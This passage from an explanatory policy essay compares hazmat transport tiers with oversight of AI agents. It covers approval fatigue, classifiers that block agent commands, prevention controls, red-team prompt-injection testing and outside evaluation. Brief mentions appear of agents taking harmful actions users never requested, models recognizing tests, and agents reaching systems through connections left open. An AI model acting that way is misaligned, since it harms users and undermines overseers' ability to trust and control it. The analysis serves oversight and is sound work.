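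Keeping a person on board would preserve much of the current emergency response but give up most of the labor savings. That might be worthwhile for chlorine, where one bad release could cost far more than many years of wages. The person would be more useful as an attendant trained to handle the cargo than as a backup driver who has to take the wheel suddenly after hours of watching the software drive.

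### From trucks to software agents

California restricted driverless trucks using an existing danger scale, which shippers already apply and police can check from the roadside. A legislature could restrict AI agents in the same way, using grades that other regulators already maintain. For example, it could bar agents from controlling dams with a high hazard rating, or plants covered by the federal chemical accident rule, until their operators had passed specified tests. Officials could apply such a rule without first measuring each model's abilities.

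Severity alone does not justify treating software differently from a person, though. A ruptured chlorine tank can poison the same number of people whether software or a person was driving, so a strict worst-case grade would put both trucks in the same tier. California's ban also reflects doubt about how often the software will fail and how well anyone will respond when it does. Justifying a similar restriction on the water utility's agent would require comparing it with the operators it replaces, including what they do outside written procedures, such as noticing an unfamiliar smell near the chlorine tanks.

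A harmless record is weaker evidence of readiness for dangerous work in a software agent than in a truck. Hauling chlorine takes mostly the same driving skills as hauling other cargo, but an agent that has answered the utility's billing questions for a year has shown little about its ability to set chemical doses. To get relevant practice, the agent would have to work in a simulated plant or propose doses that engineers check. Such practice is cheaper and safer than driving a million miles, but there is evidence that AI models sometimes recognize tests, which makes good results in a simulation harder to trust.

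The trucking rule is also easier to enforce. The shipper declares the cargo before the truck leaves, the cargo stays the same during the trip, and officers can stop the truck at points along its route. The accounting firm's assistant, by contrast, could start the day with access to one mailbox and receive a password to a hospital's network that afternoon. Nobody would update its risk label at that point, and no inspector would check it. The hospital itself would have to refuse the connection, as a tunnel operator turns away a truck carrying dangerous cargo.

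Stopping is a problem for both a driverless truck and a water utility's AI agent. A truck that can't continue may pull over, but someone still needs to guard its cargo. Similarly, if the utility's agent shuts itself down, the city still needs treated water.

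## Whether stricter oversight at the top reduces harm

Putting every deployment in the right tier prevents harm only if the tiers' extra requirements work. In hazmat transport, the evidence on whether they work is good for a few kinds of equipment but poor for the tiers as a whole. This field ought to supply the best evidence, since governments have regulated it for decades and carriers must report what goes wrong.

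### The transport record

Carriers reported about 15,000 hazmat incidents to PHMSA in 2010 and more than 20,000 a year in the early 2020s. Most were small leaks, and parcel companies report many of them, so the increase doesn't show that transport became more dangerous. In a typical year the cargo itself kills roughly five to fifteen people, not counting those killed by the impact of a crash. Trucks account for about nine in ten incidents and, in most years, nearly all the deaths.

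The federal Commodity Flow Survey estimated that US businesses shipped about 3 billion tons of hazardous materials in 2017, mostly gasoline and other flammable liquids. There is around one death for every few hundred million tons shipped. Reported damage usually ranges from tens of millions of dollars to a little over $100 million a year, but the reports understate the largest accidents, such as the East Palestine derailment, which cost Norfolk Southern more than $1 billion.

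A single accident can kill more people than many ordinary years combined. In 1996, oxygen generators that a contractor had shipped improperly started a fire on ValuJet Flight 592, and all 110 people on board died. Railroads often go a year without a death from hazardous materials, but the chlorine release at Graniteville killed nine people in one night.

Gasoline kills more people in transport than any other hazardous material, yet a tank truck of gasoline needs no safety permit. This fits grading by severity, because gasoline deaths are spread across many small accidents, while a single chlorine release could be a large disaster. The cargoes that do need permits have killed far fewer people, though five died in 2023 when a truck carrying about 7,500 gallons of ammonia crashed near Teutopolis, Illinois.

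It is hard to tell how much the permits, routes and security plans contributed to the low toll from the most dangerous cargoes. Train accidents of every kind became much rarer after 1980, as railroads invested in better track and equipment. Some water plants also switched from chlorine gas to bleach. No comparable country moved the same cargo on the same roads without the extra rules.

Even without those complications, the disasters that matter most are too rare for their numbers to show much about whether stricter rules work. Suppose that, without such rules, a release killing ten or more people would happen on average once every 15 years. The chance of having none in 20 years would be about 26 percent. If the rules halved the rate, the chance would be about 51 percent, or only about twice as high. After 20 years without such a release, someone who began with even odds that the rules worked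 should therefore be only about two-thirds confident that they did.

### Stronger tank cars

Researchers get clearer answers by studying what happens after an accident begins. The railroad and tank car industries keep a database of more than 40,000 tank cars damaged since 1970 and use it to estimate how likely each design is to release its cargo in a derailment. The estimate is about 20 percent for an older Class 111 car without an outer steel jacket, the kind that burned at Lac-Mégantic, and below 5 percent for the DOT-117, the thicker and better protected design that US regulators adopted in 2015.

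This method compares only cars that derailed, so the falling number of derailments can't distort it. But it isn't an experiment, and relatively few DOT-117 cars had derailed when engineers made the estimate, so they had to rely partly on how similar features had performed in older designs.

The East Palestine derailment allows a rough comparison of weaker and stronger tank cars in the same accident. Several of the weaker Class 111 cars broke open, and their contents caught fire. The pressure cars carrying vinyl chloride, built to a stronger standard, survived the impact.

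The improvement is large but doesn't eliminate leaks. Suppose 20 cars derail, each with a 20 percent chance of leaking. On average, four would leak, and at least one almost certainly would. With a 4 percent chance for each car, the average falls to 0.8, but the chance of at least one leak is still about 56 percent.

Congress gave shippers until 2029 to stop using the older tank cars for all flammable liquids. The stronger cars are probably the best-supported safety measure in hazmat transport, and they work even when no one is paying attention. The evidence for measures that depend on people is weaker. For instance, carriers' crash rates fell by about 4 percent after they got their first safety permits, but other changes could explain the drop.

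### Four security tiers for chemical plants

The United States has also tried severity tiers on fixed sites. In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security started the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which covered plants, warehouses and other sites that someone might attack or steal from. Any site holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to fill in an online questionnaire. More than 40,000 did so, and the department judged fewer than one in ten to be high-risk.

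The department sorted the high-risk sites, about 3,500 in 2013, into four tiers. The top tier never held more than a few hundred sites, and most sites were in the bottom two. Every site had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fences, background checks and cybersecurity. The department let each site choose its type of fence, but expected more from a fence at a Tier 1 site than at a Tier 4 site.

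The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2013 that the scoring relied mainly on how many people an attack might kill or injure, and ignored economic losses and how vulnerable each site was. The department's scale was close to a pure measure of severity, and the GAO objected because the law called for a measure of risk. The department later adopted a method that took more account of vulnerability and threat.

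A second audit, in 2015, found that the department relied on sites' own calculations of how far a toxic cloud would travel. From a sample, GAO estimated that about 44 percent of sites with a toxic release hazard had reported the wrong distance, so some could have been in the wrong tier or wrongly left out of the program. The packing group at Lac-Mégantic was wrong for a similar reason, as the regulator had not checked the classifier's figures.

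Some sites never reported to the Department of Homeland Security. One was a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, which exploded in April 2013, killing 15 people. It had held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold, but the department didn't know the depot existed. No requirement in any tier could have helped there, and an AI regulator would have the same problem with an operator who connected an agent to a water plant without reporting it.

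One encouraging effect of the program was that more than 3,000 sites, according to the department, reduced, removed or changed their holdings of dangerous chemicals and so left the high-risk group. This made the worst case milder if the sites needed less of the chemical, but some of the danger moved to the roads if they just took more frequent deliveries.

GAO reported in 2018 that the department still had no measure of how much the program reduced sites' vulnerability. Congress ended the program on July 28, 2023, apparently unintentionally, by letting its legal authority expire. The department could no longer require sites to report their chemicals, inspect them, or check their employees against the terrorist watch list. It had been doing about 160 inspections a month and finding at least one security gap in more than a third of them. At that rate, the first year without inspections would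 have left gaps at more than 600 sites undetected. Congress had not renewed the program two years later and doesn't seem to have done so since.

The program's lapse in 2023 is a poor natural experiment. Terrorists had not caused a mass release from an American chemical plant before the program began, so an absence of attacks since the lapse would be expected whether or not the program worked. Security gaps would be a better measure, but the inspectors who used to count them no longer have the authority to enter the plants.

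### What a top tier could demand

An AI regulator has at least five kinds of requirement to choose from. For the water utility's agent, they might look like this.

| Requirement | At the water utility | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | An engineer confirms each dose | The engineer stops checking |
| Monitoring | Software flags or blocks unusual commands | It misses one, or reacts too late |
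| Outside testing | Independent experts try to make the agent choose a harmful dose | The failure needs conditions nobody tested |
| Withheld permission | A separate controller rejects doses outside fixed limits | Someone sets the limits wrongly |
| Prohibition | No agent may set doses | People make the same mistake without the agent |

Human approval is the most common demand and the cheapest to write into a rule. It also has the most evidence against it.

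### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running most commands. According to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. As an alternative, Anthropic developed auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each command and blocks the dangerous ones.

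To compare human review with a classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

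Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused only 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6 percent overall. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A second layer of protection adds much less when it tends to miss the same cases as the first.

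Ordinary users behave similarly. They approve 97 percent of individual requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself. However, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but people evidently read a plan more closely than a command late in a long series.

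Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

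The testers had no stake in the code, whereas a water engineer who approves a dose knows that a city will drink the water, so the figures should not be applied unchanged to a treatment plant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. But its classifier hands control back to the user after blocking three actions in a row, when a tired user may be least prepared to judge what went wrong.

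### Why approval gets worse with practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An approver has to follow a long plan, understand each step, foresee side effects and resist a confident explanation while the agent works faster than anyone can read. The approver also gets less practice at the underlying job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the better a system works, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

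Their position paper draws much of its support from other kinds of automation. In one study it cites, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became about 30 percent less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether experienced doctors at four Polish clinics lost skill after the clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain some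 of the fall.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among cluttered objects, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A catastrophic dose would be far rarer than that.

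Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could affect the agent's training. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train later versions on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor smooth explanations over sound ones. This feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and have not measured it.

One reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, is that a search engine returns a page to read while an agent acts. Some evidence supports the objection, however. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be replacing routine approval with more selective supervision.

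Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list would suit the water utility. An engineer could write down a dose before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor the engineer's judgment. The utility could rotate engineers, have them regularly work without the agent, and set no speed targets for anyone who approves doses. It could also plant errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans.

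Planted errors test the engineers and should also improve their attention, because they see dangerous doses more often. If an engineer catches 30 planted errors in a row, the utility can be 95 percent confident that the engineer catches at least about 90 percent of similar errors. The utility learns little about the kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

### Why detection may not be enough

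Approval and monitoring have to work before the harm becomes permanent. Nagaraj and Lee, whose model of shared faults in fleets of agents was discussed earlier, also prove a theorem about a single agent that can do something irreversible.

They give the operator three kinds of control: review, which detects bad actions; reversibility, which covers backups and other ways to limit or undo damage; and prevention, which makes some share of the catastrophic actions impossible. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent of the agent's tasks.

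Let θ be the smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe, p the highest probability of a catastrophe per task in any of the attack scenarios considered, and τ the tail level, which is 0.99 for the worst 1 percent. Without prevention, the expected shortfall is at least

θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ)),

however much review and reversibility the operator adds. If this minimum is higher than the loss the operator is willing to accept, the agent needs prevention.

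In one example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and occurs in about 0.59 percent of tasks. Catastrophes make up about 59 percent of the worst 1 percent of tasks, so the average loss in that group is at least about $29,500. The acceptable loss is $2,500, and no combination of review and backups is enough to meet it. An engineer could calculate this before anyone built the agent.

The proof rests on four assumptions. First, total harm is a sum of separate losses, which the controls reduce by predictable proportions. Second, more review or reversibility shrinks the recoverable losses towards zero, with diminishing returns. Third, only prevention affects the irreversible loss. Fourth, the operator judges risk by expected shortfall across a finite list of scenarios.

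As in their fleet model, much depends on the assumption that review can't stop the irreversible action in time. Nagaraj and Lee say this is a claim about how a particular system is built, and that the system's designers must defend it. The assumption is false for a water plant whose staff test the water before it reaches the first homes.

If review can stop a catastrophic action with probability q, the minimum is multiplied by 1 − q. Anthropic's experiment provides values to try for q, although they come from a different setting and Nagaraj and Lee's own numbers are only illustrative. The testers' 13.6 percent would lower the minimum from about $29,700 to $25,700. The classifier's 89 percent would lower it to about $3,300, which is still above the limit. Most catastrophes in the example cost more than $50,000, and in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation the expected shortfall without prevention was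 about $148,000. Review would have to stop more than 98 percent of catastrophes to reduce that shortfall to $2,500.

A weaker version of the claim therefore holds without the disputed assumption. Detection can be enough for irreversible harm, but only if it is much more reliable than anything in Anthropic's experiment. The number of tasks also matters. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, review reduced catastrophes to about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions. At that rate, an operator running a million sessions a year would still have about 660 catastrophes.

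For prevention, they suggest either a permission that the agent can't hold or a separate route for irreversible actions, with its own authorization and no agent involved. The utility's dosing controller is an example of the first. Like the stronger tank car, it works at any hour.

Prevention can also fail. Anthropic's agents reached real companies because someone had left open a connection that was supposed to be closed. A controller that limits chlorine does not prevent faults within its limits, such as a dose that is wrong for that day's water. A top tier that relied on withheld permissions would therefore still need people to check that the permissions had been withheld.

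### Relaxing approval as agents prove reliable

Many researchers and developers favor graduated autonomy, in which people closely supervise a new agent and relax the approval requirements as it proves reliable. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is compatible with this because it asks organizations to choose when a person must approve an action, such as when the action is irreversible. Operators could then save people's attention for the most important decisions.

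Basing oversight on an AI's track record works well for an office assistant at an accounting firm. After the assistant has drafted 2,000 replies and its user has corrected three, the firm knows its error rate fairly accurately and can let it send routine messages without review. A mistake at that stage would be embarrassing, and the firm would add it to the record.

Trials are a poor way to measure the risk of catastrophes. Even if the water utility's agent proposed no dangerous doses during its 180-day trial, that result would still be consistent with about six such proposals a year.

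The record may also be misleading if engineers approved doses while it accumulated, because a dangerous proposal that they missed, and that happened to do no harm, would count as a success. The utility should therefore let the agent earn more freedom over actions that staff can reverse in time, and keep the controller's limits fixed no matter how well the agent performs.

### Outside testing and the power to block

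The previous requirements apply mainly to operators. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed separate requirements for the companies that build the most advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

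The proposals build on Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier framework that would have developers publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that developers would publish the reports at least every six months and that the evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer. Because developers might choose the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. Hazmat shippers have no such check on their classifications, and the errors at Lac-Mégantic and in CFATS suggest that they would benefit from one.

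Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. One obvious reason for suspicion is that a large developer can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a small competitor. This is a reason to check the rules for unnecessary costs, but it doesn't show that the tests would miss dangers.

Safety advocates had raised the opposite objection to an earlier draft, a confidential Anthropic proposal for a federal bill that Politico obtained in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the threshold for blocking a model was more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which closely follows California's definition of a catastrophe. Advocates argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop,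 and Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

A threshold like this defines how severe the harm must be, but not how likely. Suppose evaluators think there is a 2 percent chance that a model will enable an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths, far above the threshold of 50. Officials still could not block the model if a court required them to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, but they could block almost every advanced model if the court accepted any possibility at all. For rare catastrophes, the standard of proof would affect more decisions than the death threshold.

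The waiting period has a similar limitation. Ninety days without an incident would be almost no evidence that a system is free of failures that occur once in several years. The delay is useful only if people use it to look for flaws. In that time, evaluators inside a company could find flaws that show up under deliberate attack or in heavy use, and fix some of them.

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack its models with hidden instructions while they ran in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below about 0.4 percent. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repeated attempts at a scenario nearly always have the same result, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the upper limit on the success rate is probably about 4 percent.

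Tests are more informative when they find flaws than when they don't. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, found attacks that got past the same classifier, and Anthropic used them to improve it. On Apollo's full set of attacks, the share the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improvement also held for attacks Anthropic had never seen. Overseers in the top tier should probably judge outside testing by the flaws it finds and the developer fixes, and give much less credit for a clean report.

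### Requiring good management instead of fixed rules

All of these measures assume that a regulator knows what to require. In their 2025 article *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators can know this for most uses of AI, because the technology is too varied and changes too fast. They prefer management-based regulation, which requires each company to identify its own risks, write and follow a plan to control them, check the results and revise the plan. Regulators or outside auditors then inspect the plan and how well the company carries it out.

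They compare this to a dog's leash, which allows movement but works only while someone holds the other end. The leash should be stronger for a more dangerous system or setting, and they suggest first asking what the worst outcome could be. It should also be stronger after bad past performance, with more frequent monitoring or a requirement that the regulator approve the plan.

The approach has succeeded elsewhere. Several US states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution, but not to carry out the plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found that toxic releases fell more in those states than in others, although the effect seemed to fade after about six years. Coglianese and Crum also cite a study that found fewer illnesses after juice producers had to identify and control the points where contamination could occur.

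Pollution and food poisoning, however, happen often enough to measure. A factory can measure its emissions every year, see whether its plan is working, and correct it. An operator that has never had a catastrophe has no such feedback, and "bad past performance" can't trigger closer supervision until something has gone wrong. Coglianese and Crum give chemical plant security as one example of management-based regulation. Under CFATS, thousands of sites wrote and followed plans for years, and GAO still couldn't say how much less vulnerable they were.

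Coglianese and Crum recognize that companies may produce plans that nobody uses, so they regard audits as essential. The evidence on approval raises another problem for the "leash" they propose, which depends on continuous human vigilance. One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software didn't correctly identify her. The operator who was supposed to take over was reportedly watching television on her phone.

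Still, some of the best ideas for keeping people alert are management practices that are hard to specify in a fixed rule, such as rotating staff or separating approval from production targets. Coglianese and Crum also accept fixed rules where a risk and its remedy are well understood. Their position would allow a top tier in which a regulator prohibits a short list of irreversible actions and lets the operator decide how to manage everything else.

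For the water utility, the regulator could set the controller's highest and lowest doses and require that the agent be unable to change them. The utility would write its own plan for shifts, training, planted errors and model updates. An auditor would have no catastrophes to count, but could track smaller events frequent enough to compare from year to year: how many planted errors engineers caught, how many times the controller rejected a dose, and how long staff took to find out why.
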